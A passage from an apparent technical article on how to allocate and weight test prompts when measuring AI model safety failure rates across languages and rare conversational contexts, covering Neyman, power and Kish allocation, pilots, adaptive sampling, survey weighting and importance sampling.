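The split doesn't have to be exactly right. Kadane notes that small departures from the best allocation barely change the variance, and *Optimizing a mixed allocation* proves that the variance also changes little over a range of compromises between proportional and Neyman allocation. In the example, an allocation halfway between the two achieves 83 per cent of the possible reduction in variance. A developer who guessed a failure rate of 5 per cent for low-resource languages, when the true rate was 10 per cent, would give them 1,565 prompts instead of 2,035, and the variance would be less than 2 per cent above the minimum.

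### When some prompts cost more

Prompts in low-resource languages often cost more. If a prompt in stratum h costs c_h, the constraint is on total spending, Σ c_h n_h = C. The derivative becomes −W_h² S_h² / n_h² + λc_h = 0, and the rule becomes

n_h proportional to W_h S_h / √c_h

Suppose a low-resource prompt costs four times as much as any other, and the budget would still buy 10,000 prompts at the lower price. The best split is then 3,738 prompts in English, 2,630 in the other widely used languages, 845 in low-resource languages and 250 in the rare context. The number of low-resource prompts falls by more than half, but their share of spending rises from 20 to 34 per cent. This split gives a standard error of 0.160 points. Keeping the earlier proportions would put half the money into low-resource languages and give a standard error of 0.168.

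Developers may not know the costs in advance. Kadane ran into this when planning an audit of a government database: the relative costs of the strata were fairly easy to guess, but the absolute costs could have been wrong by a factor of two or even five. His solution was to replace the fixed plan with an ordered list. The auditor starts with one item from each stratum, then always adds the item that reduces the variance most per unit of cost. Raising a stratum from n_h items to n_h + 1 reduces the variance by

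W_h² S_h² / ( n_h (n_h + 1) )

Whenever the money runs out, the items examined so far form the best possible sample for what they cost. Kadane adds that the decision to stop must not depend on the results. A developer who stopped testing as soon as the failure rate looked low enough would get a misleadingly low estimate.

### Not knowing the spread in advance

All of these formulas need S_h, which depends on the failure rate the developer is trying to measure. Results from an earlier model may be a poor substitute, because the ranking of languages by failure rate can change from one model to the next. As an extreme case, suppose the new model failed in 10 per cent of English conversations and 1 per cent of low-resource ones, the reverse of the example. The old Neyman split would then give a variance 26 per cent higher than proportional allocation.

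Neyman recognised this danger. He suggested estimating the spreads with a "preliminary enquiry", now usually called a pilot, but warned that a wrong adjustment could be worse than none. He recommended proportional allocation for surveys that measure many unrelated things, because a split that suits one of them may not suit another. Safety tests often measure unrelated things too. For a model that rarely refuses anything, such as Apertus-v1.5 in Hausa, the best split for measuring unsafe answers would be poor for measuring over-refusal.

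Small pilots are especially unreliable for rare failures. Cai and Rafi (2022), in *On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots*, studied experiments that compare a treated group with an untreated one, where the two groups correspond to strata. They found that using a small pilot to set the group sizes can give a less precise result than making the groups equal, however large the main experiment is. This happens when the groups have similar spreads or when the outcome has high kurtosis, meaning that rare extreme values account for much of the variation. A yes-or-no outcome with a 1 per cent failure rate has a kurtosis of about 98, compared with 3 for a bell curve.

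### A pilot with no failures

The worst case is a stratum that produces no failures in the pilot, because its estimated spread is then zero and Neyman's formula gives it no further prompts. *When and How to Pilot* (Yamin, 2026) gives p^m + (1 − p)^m as the probability that all m results in a group with failure rate p are identical. With a pilot of 50 prompts per stratum, this probability is 61 per cent for English and 36 per cent for the other widely used languages, but only 0.5 per cent for low-resource languages. The developer would therefore be most likely to stop testing English, which accounts for 60 per cent of use.

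Finding no failures in 50 prompts is weak evidence of safety, since this happens about one time in 20 when the true failure rate is nearly 6 per cent. If the developer relied on the 50 pilot prompts for English and tested no more, English alone would give the overall estimate a standard error of at least 0.84 percentage points, six times the figure for Neyman allocation. If the developer also discarded the pilot results, it would have no estimate for English and therefore none for all use.

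A simple remedy is to add one imaginary safe result and one imaginary unsafe result to each stratum's pilot. A stratum with no failures in 50 prompts then has an assumed rate of 1 in 52, or 1.9 per cent. If the other pilot estimates were correct, English would get about 5,300 prompts and the standard error would be 0.134 points, almost the minimum. A fixed lower limit on each stratum's share of the sample also prevents the problem, but Yamin shows that no single limit works well, because a high limit wastes prompts after an informative pilot and a low one gives little protection after a poor pilot.

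Yamin proposes moving from an equal split towards Neyman's allocation only as far as the pilot evidence supports. For two groups, the experimenter calculates a range of plausible values for each group's standard deviation and puts the midpoints into Neyman's formula. When the ranges are wide, the groups stay nearly equal in size, and as the pilot grows, the split approaches Neyman's. Yamin extends the method to several strata and tests it in simulations based on four field experiments. With a pilot of 30 observations, using the raw estimates gave an infinite average loss of precision in six of nine designs, because some pilots left a group with nobody in it. Yamin's method was never noticeably worse than the equal split. With 500 pilot observations in the stratified design, it achieved 47 per cent of the possible gain, compared with 31 per cent for the raw estimates.

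For two-group experiments, Yamin recommends a pilot of about n^(2/3) observations, which would be 464 prompts out of 10,000. This is probably too few for rare failures. An equal split among the four strata gives each 116 prompts, and a stratum with a 1 per cent failure rate would produce no failures in 31 per cent of such pilots.

### Updating the split during the test

A developer who sees results as they arrive can also keep adjusting the allocation. The simplest way is to estimate each S_h from the results so far and draw the next prompt from the stratum where it is expected to reduce the variance most. This fails for the same reason as a small pilot. If the first two prompts in a stratum both get safe answers, its estimated S_h is zero, so another prompt there appears to have no benefit and the developer never samples the stratum again.

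In *TS-Neyman*, Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026) avoid this by treating each spread as uncertain. After every result, their algorithm draws a random value for each S_h² from its plausible range, calculates how much another prompt in each stratum would reduce the variance if those values were true, and sends the next prompt to the stratum with the largest reduction. A stratum with few results has a wide range, so the algorithm sometimes draws a high value for it and sends it another prompt. The ranges narrow as results accumulate, and Morikawa and colleagues prove that the split converges to Neyman's.

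TS-Neyman was tested on simulated data much like a safety test, with five strata whose error rates ran from 2 per cent in the largest to 35 per cent in the smallest. For budgets between 100 and 2,000 labels, its average squared error was at most 14 per cent higher than that of Neyman allocation using the true spreads, while equal allocation's was 36 to 49 per cent higher. Simply following the current estimates gave 5 to 79 times the error of that ideal allocation.

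The pattern was similar on real data. Morikawa and colleagues sorted online comments into five strata by a classifier's confidence in labelling them. The classifier's error rate was 31.2 per cent in the least confident stratum and 2.1 per cent in the most confident. Of 2,000 labels, the ideal split gave 703 to the least confident stratum, TS-Neyman gave it 695 on average, and the simple method gave it 1,506. TS-Neyman's squared error was 7 to 14 per cent lower than that of equal allocation, while the simple method's was up to 34 times that of the ideal split. The possible gain from adapting the allocation was therefore modest compared with the possible loss from doing it badly.

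These comparisons exaggerate the danger for a developer who starts with more data. In another of their simulations, with continuous outcomes, the simple method did almost as well as the ideal split when it started with five results per stratum instead of two. But five results is far too few for failures that happen once in a hundred conversations. TS-Neyman also assumes that each result arrives before the next choice, but a developer who hires annotators usually gets results in batches.

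Adaptive testing can instead aim to find as many serious failures as possible. In *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (2026), adaptive strategies with a budget of 50 tests recovered 66 to 86 per cent of what a search with perfect knowledge would have recovered, compared with about 24 per cent for random or uniform testing. A developer can't use the fraction of tests that fail in such a search to estimate the overall failure rate, because the search concentrates on cases where failure is likely.

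### Using another model to guess where the spread is

A smaller model can sometimes provide an estimate of the spread within each stratum before any human labels a response. In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) have a small model answer each test question ten times. They put questions on which all ten answers agree into one stratum and divide the rest into four more by how much the answers differ in meaning. They use the typical level of agreement in each stratum to estimate its spread, then use that estimate to decide how many of the target model's answers to label there.

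Liu and colleagues tested the method on four benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and image understanding. With 70 labels, the squared error was up to 28 per cent lower than with a simple random sample. The method needed 15 to 28 per cent fewer labels than random sampling to reach the same precision, with an average reduction of 22.9 per cent.

They also compared several allocation rules on one benchmark, keeping the five strata fixed. The figures are averages over budgets from 50 to 800 labels.

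| Allocation rule | Labels in each stratum | Squared error (simple random sample = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional | Proportional to size | 91.4 |
| Equal | The same number | 90.9 |
| Power | Proportional to the square root of size | 86.3 |
| Approximate Neyman | Proportional to size × (estimated spread + 0.75) | 83.7 |
| Neyman with the true spreads | Proportional to size × true spread | 82.8 |

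About half of the improvement came from stratification, since proportional allocation alone reduced the error by 8.6 per cent. Small differences between the rules are weak evidence that one is better than another. With 100 labels, the approximate rule scored 80.7 and the theoretically best one 85.7, a difference that must be largely due to chance variation in the simulations.

The 0.75 in the approximate rule stops a stratum from losing nearly all its labels when the small model's answers agree, and each stratum also gets at least one label. A constant of 0.75 is very cautious. The spread of a yes-or-no result can't exceed 0.5, so no stratum can be sampled at more than 1.67 times the rate of another. This is probably too cautious for rare failures. In the invented example, it would give low-resource languages 1,071 prompts, much closer to the proportional 900 than to the ideal 2,035.

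It's uncertain how well the approach would work for safety. Liu and colleagues used questions whose answers a program can check, and they note that grading errors are a problem for open-ended answers, which most safety responses are. The same cases must also be difficult for both the small model and the target model, which a developer would have to check for each pair. Fogliato and colleagues found that Neyman allocation based on a classifier's own confidence was sometimes less precise than a simple random sample. On one dataset, it gave too few labels to images on which the classifier was confident but often wrong. They recommend proportional allocation as the default, and Neyman allocation only if the predictions are well calibrated, meaning that cases predicted to succeed 90 per cent of the time do.

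The same mathematics can help a developer who has a judge model score every response and pays people to check some of them. Mozer, Pashley and Miratrix (2026) derive a version of Neyman's rule for this case in *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes*, replacing S_h with the spread of the judge model's errors.

### A precise average can hide a small stratum

Neyman allocation gives the rare context three times its proportional number of prompts, but that is still only 301. If the failure rate in that context rose from 20 to 30 per cent, the overall rate would rise from 2.3 to 2.4 per cent, a change smaller than one standard error. In a million conversations, there would be 1,000 more failures, all in the rare context, and an evaluator looking only at the overall rate would probably miss them.

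A higher failure rate doesn't necessarily bring a stratum many more prompts. Outcomes vary most when the model fails half the time, and even then the rare context would get only 374 prompts. At higher failure rates its allocation would fall, reaching zero if the model failed in every conversation. Neyman's rule allocates more prompts to large strata with uncertain results, which may not be the strata where users are worst served.

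Individual languages can be smaller still. Suppose Yoruba made up 0.05 per cent of use and the model failed in 15.5 per cent of Yoruba conversations, the attack success rate that Neuwinger and colleagues measured for Apertus-v1.5. Neyman allocation would give Yoruba about 14 of the 10,000 prompts. With so few prompts, the test would have a 9 per cent chance of finding no failures, and finding four, a rate of 29 per cent, would not be unusual. The small sample would hardly affect the overall estimate, but it would make a separate estimate for Yoruba, called a domain estimate, almost useless. Morikawa and colleagues warn that optimising a single average can neglect small groups that matter for fairness or safety. They recommend setting a minimum number of tests for each stratum and choosing in advance which groups' results to report separately.

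## Measuring each language separately: oversampling and power allocation

The precision of a domain estimate depends on how many prompts its stratum gets. The standard error is S_h / √n_h, so to reach a chosen standard error SE_h, the developer needs

n_h = p_h (1 − p_h) / SE_h²

The population share doesn't appear in this formula. In the Yoruba example, a standard error of 2 percentage points takes 327 prompts instead of 14. That is 3.3 per cent of the 10,000 prompts, about 65 times Yoruba's share of use. English would take the same number if it had the same failure rate. *Model-assisted optimal allocation for planned domains using composite estimation* (Molefe and Clark, 2015) calls a domain small when its own sample is too small for a satisfactory estimate, however many people belong to it.

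### Oversampling in a national health survey

Government statisticians face this problem whenever they need figures for a small group as well as for the whole country. The US National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey examines about 5,000 people a year and deliberately includes some groups at a higher rate than their share of the population. According to *Weighting*, a guide for data analysts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the purpose is to make estimates for these groups more reliable and precise.

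CDC's *Sample Design Tables 2025-2026* set a yearly target of 1,075 non-Hispanic Black participants, or 21.5 per cent of the sample, although this group makes up 11.6 per cent of the population. Hispanic people make up 18.9 per cent of the population and 23.5 per cent of the target sample, and children under five make up 5.7 per cent of the population and 10.4 per cent of the target sample. A proportional sample of the same size would include about 580 non-Hispanic Black participants. Raising the number to 1,075 cuts the standard error of an estimate for this group by about a quarter.

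When the survey resumed in August 2021 after a pandemic pause, it stopped oversampling by race and Hispanic origin and used a new design meant to reduce contact between interviewers and participants. CDC's *Overview of Post–COVID-19 Pandemic Sample (NHANES August 2021–August 2023)* warns that some estimates for demographic groups may be less precise as a result. The National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS), the part of CDC that runs the survey, restored this oversampling for 2025–2026 (NCHS, *Supporting Statement B*, 2025).

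Oversampling works for only a limited number of groups. *National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey, 2015−2018* (Chen, Clark and colleagues, 2020) describes a design with 87 domains defined by race and Hispanic origin, income, sex and age. Most needed at least four years of data to produce acceptably reliable estimates. NCHS expects that groups defined by race, sex and age together may still be too small in the current design. A developer who wants a separate result for every type of harm in every language will have the same problem.

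### Between proportional and equal allocation

Equal allocation gives each of H strata n/H prompts. It suits a developer who cares only about the separate estimates for each stratum and has no idea how the failure rates differ. Most developers also want an overall rate, so they need an allocation between equal and proportional.

The simplest compromise is to give every stratum the same minimum number of prompts, then divide the rest in proportion to use. This is a weighted average of equal and proportional allocation, which Keto and Pahkinen (2017), in *Sample allocation for efficient model-based small area estimation*, list among the standard methods.

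Bankier's power allocation, from 1988, shrinks the differences in size between strata instead. As Keto and Pahkinen give it, the formula is

n_h proportional to X_h^q × CV_h

X_h is the total of some quantity in the stratum, q is a number between 0 and 1, and CV_h is the coefficient of variation, or the standard deviation divided by the average. For a failure rate, CV_h is √((1 − p_h)/p_h). If X_h is the number of failures, which is proportional to W_h p_h, setting q = 1 gives Neyman allocation, and q = ½ gives

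n_h proportional to √( W_h (1 − p_h) )

For rare failures, this is nearly the square root of the population share. A developer can therefore use the simpler rule n_h ∝ W_h^q without estimating any failure rates. The rule gives proportional allocation when q = 1 and equal allocation when q = 0. In the invented example, q = ½ gives the four strata 45.0, 31.8, 17.4 and 5.8 per cent of the prompts.

The statistician Leslie Kish proposed another compromise, for surveys in which national and regional estimates matter equally. The variance of the overall estimate is Σ W_h² S_h² / n_h. If every stratum counted equally, 1/H would replace W_h. Adding the two variances together and minimising the sum, with equal spreads in all strata, gives

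n_h proportional to √( W_h² + 1/H² )

The first term dominates in large strata, keeping their allocation close to proportional, while the second dominates in tiny strata and stops their samples from falling towards zero. Kalton, Brick and Lê's *Estimating components of design effects for use in sample design* applies this formula to an imaginary country with eight provinces and 5,000 households to sample. The smallest provinces, with 2 per cent of the population each, get 100 households each under proportional allocation, 625 under equal allocation and 411 under Kish's.

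The table compares the methods for the developer's 10,000 prompts. Standard errors are in percentage points.

| Allocation | English | Other widely used | Low-resource | Rare context | Error, low-resource | Error, rare context | Error, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 6,000 | 3,000 | 900 | 100 | 1.00 | 4.0 | 0.147 |
| Neyman | 4,499 | 3,165 | 2,035 | 301 | 0.67 | 2.3 | 0.133 |
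| Power, q = ½ | 4,497 | 3,180 | 1,742 | 581 | 0.72 | 1.7 | 0.134 |
| 1,000 each, rest proportional | 4,600 | 2,800 | 1,540 | 1,060 | 0.76 | 1.2 | 0.138 |
| Kish's compromise | 4,176 | 2,509 | 1,707 | 1,608 | 0.73 | 1.0 | 0.141 |
| Equal | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 0.60 | 0.8 | 0.156 |

Kish's compromise cuts the rare context's standard error to a quarter of its value under proportional allocation and makes the overall estimate slightly more precise, but English's standard error rises from 0.13 to 0.15 points. Power allocation has almost the same overall error as Neyman allocation, partly because the smaller strata in this example happen to have higher failure rates. If every stratum had the same failure rate, the variance of the overall estimate would exceed that under proportional allocation by 13 per cent with power allocation, 27 per cent with Kish's compromise and 83 per cent with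 equal allocation.

The penalties for the two compromises are modest, which supports Kish's general observation in *Multipurpose sample designs* (1988) that a survey can serve several purposes because precision changes little near the best allocation for any one of them. Simple rules can also be safer than theoretically optimal ones. Molefe (2022) notes that designs optimised for both small areas and the whole population sometimes give the smallest areas no sample, while power allocation gives every area some and loses very little precision.

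A less obvious weakness of power allocation is that the result depends on how finely the developer divides the strata. Suppose the low-resource stratum consists of 60 languages with 0.15 per cent of use each. With q = ½, these languages get 17 per cent of the prompts as one stratum but 62 per cent as 60 strata, and English falls from 4,497 prompts to about 2,070. Each small language still gets only about 103 prompts, enough for a standard error of 3 points at a failure rate of 10 per cent. Under proportional allocation, splitting a stratum leaves its total unchanged. A developer who uses power allocation should therefore settle the list of languages before choosing q.

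### Starting from the precision needed

The methods above divide a fixed number of prompts. Choudhry, Rao and Hidiroglou (2012), in *On sample allocation for efficient domain estimation*, instead set a maximum error for each stratum and for the population as a whole, then used numerical optimisation to find the smallest total sample that meets all the limits. They tested this on data from Canada's monthly retail trade survey. If prices differ between languages, a developer can minimise total cost in the same way.

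Suppose the developer wants a standard error of at most 1 point in every stratum and at most 0.15 points overall. The rare context needs 1,600 prompts to meet its own limit, far more than the overall estimate requires. The other strata can follow Neyman's rule, because the overall limit already makes their samples large enough to meet the 1-point limit. The smallest sample that meets both limits has 8,994 prompts: 3,430 in English, 2,413 in the other widely used languages, 1,551 in low-resource languages and 1,600 in the rare context. Proportional allocation with 10,000 prompts would be barely more precise overall and would leave the rare context with a standard error four times the limit.

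The form of the limit strongly affects the number of prompts needed when failures are rare. Choudhry and colleagues limited the coefficient of variation of each estimate, which is its standard error divided by the true value. A limit of 10 per cent would require 9,900 prompts in English and only 400 in the rare context, because a small rate is hard to measure in relative terms. A language with a failure rate of 0.1 per cent would need 99,900 prompts, so most of the money would be spent where the model is safest.

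Limits in percentage points have the opposite defect. In that very safe language, ten prompts would in theory give a standard error of 1 point, but ten safe answers in a row are also quite likely when the true rate is 5 per cent. A sensible approach combines a limit in percentage points with a minimum sample for every language.

### Weighting the results back

A developer who has oversampled some strata can restore their true shares by giving each result a design weight, which is 1 divided by the case's probability of selection. Out of a million conversations, equal allocation selects 2,500 of the 600,000 in English, so each stands for 240 conversations. It selects 2,500 of the 10,000 in the rare context, so each stands for 4. If y_i is 1 for an unsafe response and 0 for a safe one, and w_i is the weight, the overall estimate is

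P̂ = Σ w_i y_i / Σ w_i

This gives the same answer as multiplying each stratum's rate by its population share.

Leaving out the weights can make the model with the higher overall failure rate look better. Suppose a second model fails in 0.5 per cent of English conversations, 1 per cent in other widely used languages, 12 per cent in low-resource languages and 24 per cent in the rare context. Its overall failure rate is 1.9 per cent, compared with 2.3 for the first model. But with 2,500 prompts in each stratum, the unweighted rate is 9.4 per cent for the second model and 8.25 for the first. A developer who is more worried about the small strata may still have good reason to prefer the first model, but the separate estimates show that reason directly, whereas the unweighted average obscures it and doesn't reflect anyone's actual use.

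For example, CDC estimates from the health survey's 2015–2016 data that 32.1 per cent of American adults had high blood pressure, while the unweighted figure is 35.9 per cent. This is partly because Black adults had higher rates of the condition and Black people made up 21.4 per cent of the sample but only 11.9 per cent after weighting. The error was much larger among Hispanic adults, whose rate was 33.4 per cent unweighted and 23.1 per cent weighted, partly because the sample included too many older Hispanic people.

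The figures for Hispanic adults show that a domain estimate can need weights too. If a third of the prompts in a Swahili test set are attempts to override the model's instructions, the unweighted failure rate would badly overstate the rate for ordinary Swahili users, even if the developer never combined Swahili with another language. Prompts written specially for the test also have no selection probabilities, because nobody selected them from real conversations. Weighting can still restore the balance between languages and between types of request, but it can't make artificially difficult prompts representative.

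### What unequal weights cost

Weights usually make an estimate less precise, because a few heavily weighted results can move it a long way. Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect, the variance of an estimate divided by the variance from a simple random sample of the same size. Kish's approximation is

design effect = n Σ W_h² / n_h = 1 + (coefficient of variation of the weights)²

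For equal allocation among the developer's four strata, the formula gives 4 × (0.60² + 0.30² + 0.09² + 0.01²), or 1.83. The 10,000 prompts would have an effective sample size of only about 5,460. In the national survey's plan for 2025–2026, oversampling by race and Hispanic origin gives only 1.09, a small loss of precision for nearly doubling the number of Black participants.

The formula assumes that results vary equally in every stratum. In the invented example they don't, and the true variance under equal allocation is only 1.13 times that under proportional allocation, because the extra prompts go to the strata with the most variable results.

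Kalton and colleagues regard the formula as good enough for most household surveys, since the variance of a yes-or-no answer is similar for any proportion between 20 and 80 per cent. In an example they give where the formula fails, one region has 80 per cent of the population and a proportion of 5 per cent, the other has 20 per cent of the population and a proportion of 50 per cent, and the survey samples 1,000 people in each. The formula gives a design effect of 1.36, but the variance is actually 0.92 times that of a proportional sample. Safety failure rates are often well below 20 per cent and differ severalfold between strata, so a developer should calculate the variance from estimated failure rates instead of using the formula.

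Little and Vartivarian point out in *Does Weighting for Nonresponse Increase the Variance of Survey Means?* that Kish's formula also leaves out the error that weights remove. With equal allocation, the unweighted average in the example is wrong by almost 6 points. Its standard error is also larger, at 0.26 points compared with 0.16 for the weighted estimate, because it counts the highly variable rare context as a quarter of the total.

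Extreme weights on individual prompts are more dangerous. Liu and colleagues tested an earlier approach that selected each prompt with a probability based on a small model's uncertainty, then weighted it by the inverse of that probability. It did no better than simple random sampling on any of their four benchmarks. When the small model had low uncertainty about a prompt that was difficult for the target model, the prompt was unlikely to be selected and so received a huge weight if it was. Liu and colleagues avoided this by giving every prompt in a stratum the same weight.

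### Ten languages with 699 prompts each

For the joint exercise by government AI institutes, Vij and colleagues planned an equal allocation, with the same 699 prompts for each language: 251 attempts to override the model's instructions, 148 prompts on privacy, and 100 each on intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. Translators didn't complete every set. Cantonese, for example, had only 148 prompts, all on privacy or intellectual property.

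At the two models' average acceptability rates of 85.1 and 73.7 per cent, a full set of 699 prompts gives standard errors of 1.3 and 1.7 points, or 95 per cent margins of about ±2.6 and ±3.3 points. For the difference between two languages, the margins grow to about ±3.7 and ±4.6 points if the results are independent. A test of this size has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true gap of a little over 5 points between two languages with rates near 85 per cent. Detecting a 3-point gap with the same probability would take about 2,200 prompts per language.

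Using translations of the same prompts in every language makes comparisons between languages somewhat more precise. A prompt that gets the same verdict in both languages adds nothing to the difference between them, so only disagreements add random error. At a rate of 85 per cent in both languages, independent verdicts would differ on about a quarter of prompts. If they differed on only 15 per cent, the standard error of the difference would fall from 1.9 to 1.5 points.

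Results for one type of harm in one language are much less precise. With 100 prompts and a rate of 85 per cent, the margin of error is 7 points either way. This makes the exercise's surprising result on privacy less certain for one model, where English scored about 8 points below the best other language. If all ten languages had the same true rate of 85 per cent, with 148 independent results each, the best of the other nine would still score about 4 points above English on average. The 14-point gap for the other model is harder to attribute to chance.

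The mixture of prompts also affects each language's overall score. Attempts to override instructions make up 36 per cent of a full set, and the models handled these worst. If a model gave acceptable answers to half of them and to 90 per cent of everything else, it would score 76 per cent on the test. If such attempts were 1 per cent of real use, its score weighted by use would be nearly 90 per cent. The 699-prompt design is reasonable for comparing languages under the same conditions, but its average doesn't estimate how often an ordinary user would get an acceptable answer.

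### The worst of sixty languages

Comparing dozens of languages makes chance differences look real. Suppose a model's true failure rate is exactly 5 per cent in each of 60 languages, and each language is tested with 200 prompts. The standard error for each language is 1.5 percentage points. On average, the highest measured failure rate will be about 9 per cent and the lowest about 2 per cent. In a ranking, the model would appear to fail more than four times as often in the worst language as in the best, although the true rates are identical.

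Real differences can be far larger than this. Even with only 200 prompts per language, the attack success rate of Apertus-v1.5 in Yoruba would be about 14 standard errors above its average for all languages. The risk is mostly in the middle of the ranking, where a developer might spend training money on a language that came tenth from the bottom by chance.

If the developer tests each of 60 languages for a difference from the average at the 5 per cent significance level, about three will appear different by chance. Dividing the significance level by 60 keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5 per cent, but a difference must exceed 3.3 standard errors instead of 2, so the test will miss more real problems. In safety work, a missed problem can be worse than a false alarm. A better use of the budget is to test every language with a moderate number of prompts, then retest the worst-looking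 ones with new prompts. Selecting languages for their poor first results tends to exaggerate those results but not the retest results, so the developer should report the two separately.

### Borrowing information between languages

When a language has few prompts, results from similar languages can make its estimate more stable. The usual method is a weighted average of the language's own failure rate and the rate for its group:

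estimate = γ_h p̂_h + (1 − γ_h) p̂_group, where γ_h = A / (A + S_h² / n_h)

A is the variance of the true failure rates among the languages in the group. If the languages differ little, or the sample is small, γ_h is low and the estimate moves towards the group's rate. Suppose the true failure rates in a group average 10 per cent, with a standard deviation of 4 points, and the observed rate for one language is 20 per cent on 50 prompts. Calculating S_h² from the group's rate gives a γ_h of 0.47 and an estimate of 14.7 per cent. With the same observed rate on 500 prompts, γ_h would be 0.90 and the estimate 19 per cent.

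This method changes which allocation works best. Keto and Pahkinen drew repeated samples of 112 flats from a Finnish register of 9,815 flats for sale and estimated the total price in each of 14 areas, using information from all the areas. The average percentage error across areas was 16.5 for both equal and proportional allocation, 17.6 for power allocation, and 18.4 for both Neyman allocation and the precision-target method. A new rule designed for pooled estimates did best, at 15.7. The more elaborate methods had to use floor area as a stand-in for price, so they may have done worse partly because floor area was an imperfect guide to how much prices varied within each area. A developer who plans a test using an older model's failure rates relies on a similar stand-in.

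The best-performing rule sampled no flats in the two smallest areas, yet their estimates had errors of only 7 and 8 per cent, because flats there cost about the national average. Helsinki had the largest error, nearly 23 per cent. Its flats cost more than three times the average, and the rule sampled only seven of them. When another rule sampled 21, the error fell to about 13 per cent.

A language with unusually weak safeguards is like Helsinki, and pooling will make it look safer than it is. Language family and amount of text are also uncertain guides to which languages to pool, since Llama was easier to attack in Japanese than in Swahili. Developers should publish each language's own rate and sample size beside the pooled estimate. If a language has no prompts of its own, its pooled estimate is just the group's average, which can't show that the language is an exception.

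## Rare contexts: finding and measuring failures that few conversations reach

A developer can use a language-identification tool to find Yoruba conversations in real traffic. Conversations with a user who is losing touch with reality are much harder to find, and the developer has to find them before checking how the model handles them.

The difficulty depends on what is rare. A rare context seldom comes up, but the model may fail often when it does, as in the invented example, where one context has 1 per cent of conversations and a failure rate of 20 per cent. A failure can also be rare within a common context. English conversations are plentiful, for example, but a particular grave failure might happen in only one of every 100,000. An unlisted context is one that nobody has thought to define as a stratum, so the developer doesn't know its population share or its failure rate.

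### How many conversations it takes

If each conversation has probability p of a failure, the chance of seeing none in n independent conversations is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the number needed for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p), which is roughly 3/p when p is small

In random traffic, the probability that a conversation belongs to the rare context and goes wrong is 0.01 × 0.20, or 0.002, so the developer needs about 1,500 conversations to be fairly sure of seeing one such failure. If the developer samples only conversations from the rare context, the probability of failure is 0.20 and 14 conversations are enough.

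Finding 14 natural cases still means looking through about 1,400 conversations, so sampling the context directly saves very little work if recognising a case takes as much work as judging the response. It saves a lot if a program can recognise the cases or people can write realistic prompts for the context. Fourteen conversations are also only enough to show that a problem exists. An estimate of the failure rate from so few conversations has a standard error of about 11 percentage points.

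The same calculation gives the "rule of three": if a test finds no failures in n trials, the developer can be 95 per cent confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/n. For example, 300 trials without a failure put the rate below about 1 per cent, but showing that it is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 trials without a failure.

The limit applies only to the population the developer sampled. A thousand random conversations with no failures put the overall failure rate below 0.3 per cent, but only about ten of them would come from the rare context. With ten safe responses, the failure rate in that context could still be as high as 26 per cent.

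### How rare the contexts are in practice

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives estimates for three such contexts. In a given week, about 0.15 per cent of active users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.05 per cent of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. Possible signs of psychosis or mania appeared for 0.07 per cent of users and in 0.01 per cent of messages. For heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, the figures were 0.15 per cent of users and 0.03 per cent of messages.

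By the formula above, a developer would need to sample about 30,000 random messages for a 95 per cent chance of including one with signs of psychosis or mania, and the model may have handled that message well. Yet 0.07 per cent of users is roughly 560,000 people a week, according to City AM's *ChatGPT*, a news report on the figures.

The population share also depends on whether the developer counts users or messages. In OpenAI's data, the share for psychosis and mania is seven times as large when counted by users, presumably because most of these users' messages are about other things. A developer has to use the same unit throughout when combining results.

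OpenAI warned that its estimates could change materially, because small differences in measurement have a large effect on such low figures. Suppose, for example, that 0.05 per cent of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts, and a filter catches 90 per cent of them but flags 1 per cent of all other messages. In a million messages, it flags 450 correctly and 9,995 wrongly. The flagged share is roughly 1 per cent, about 20 times the true share, and only one flagged message in 23 is a real case.

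### Screening followed by a second sample

A filter with that many false alarms can still be very useful if people check a sample of its results. Statisticians call this two-phase sampling. They take an easy measurement on a large sample, then a more laborious one on a smaller sample drawn from it with known probabilities.

In the invented example, 10,000 of a million conversations come from the rare context. Suppose a filter flags 90 per cent of these and 2 per cent of the rest, which makes 9,000 correct flags and 19,800 false ones. About 31 per cent of flagged conversations belong to the context, so to find 14 cases, reviewers need to read about 45 flagged conversations instead of 1,400 unfiltered ones.

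The false alarms waste some of the reviewers' time, but the 1,000 missed cases are a more serious problem because they may differ from the cases the filter catches. If the model fails in 18 per cent of the caught cases and 38 per cent of the missed ones, the true failure rate is 20 per cent. A developer who reviews only flagged conversations would estimate 18 per cent and overlook 380 of the 2,000 failures.

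A pattern like this is plausible, since indirect language may be hard for both the filter and the model. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) cites an earlier test in which DeepSeek-R1 responded appropriately to 96.1 per cent of explicit expressions of suicidal thoughts but only 51.9 per cent of implicit ones.

The second sample therefore has to include conversations that the filter didn't flag. This takes a lot of reviewing, because only about one in a thousand unflagged conversations is a missed case. If reviewers read 1,000 of them, they have a 36 per cent chance of finding none. The rule of three would then allow for up to about 2,900 missed cases, nearly a third as many as the filter caught. If they find one, it would have to represent 971 conversations, which makes the estimate very unstable.

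Many filters produce a score rather than a yes or no, which allows a better sampling design. The developer can divide the unflagged conversations by score, review many of those just below the threshold and fewer of the rest, and correct for the different sampling rates with design weights. The benefit depends on how accurate the scores are. If the filter is weaker in Bengali than in English, the context will look rarer in Bengali than it is, and many of the missed cases may have very low scores.

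### Importance sampling

For a rare failure in a common context, the developer has no small stratum to sample. Importance sampling instead draws conversations that look risky more often than they occur in real use, then corrects for this with weights. If p(x) is the probability of conversation x in real use, q(x) is its probability in the test, and y is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the estimated failure rate is

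(1/n) Σ [ p(x_i) / q(x_i) ] y_i

If the test draws a conversation x 50 times as often as it occurs in real use, x counts for one-fiftieth as much in the estimated failure rate. The estimate is right on average as long as q(x), the probability that the test draws x, is above zero wherever a failure is possible. Its variance is lowest when q(x) is proportional to p(x), the probability of x in real use, times the square root of the probability that x leads to a failure. This rule closely resembles Neyman allocation.

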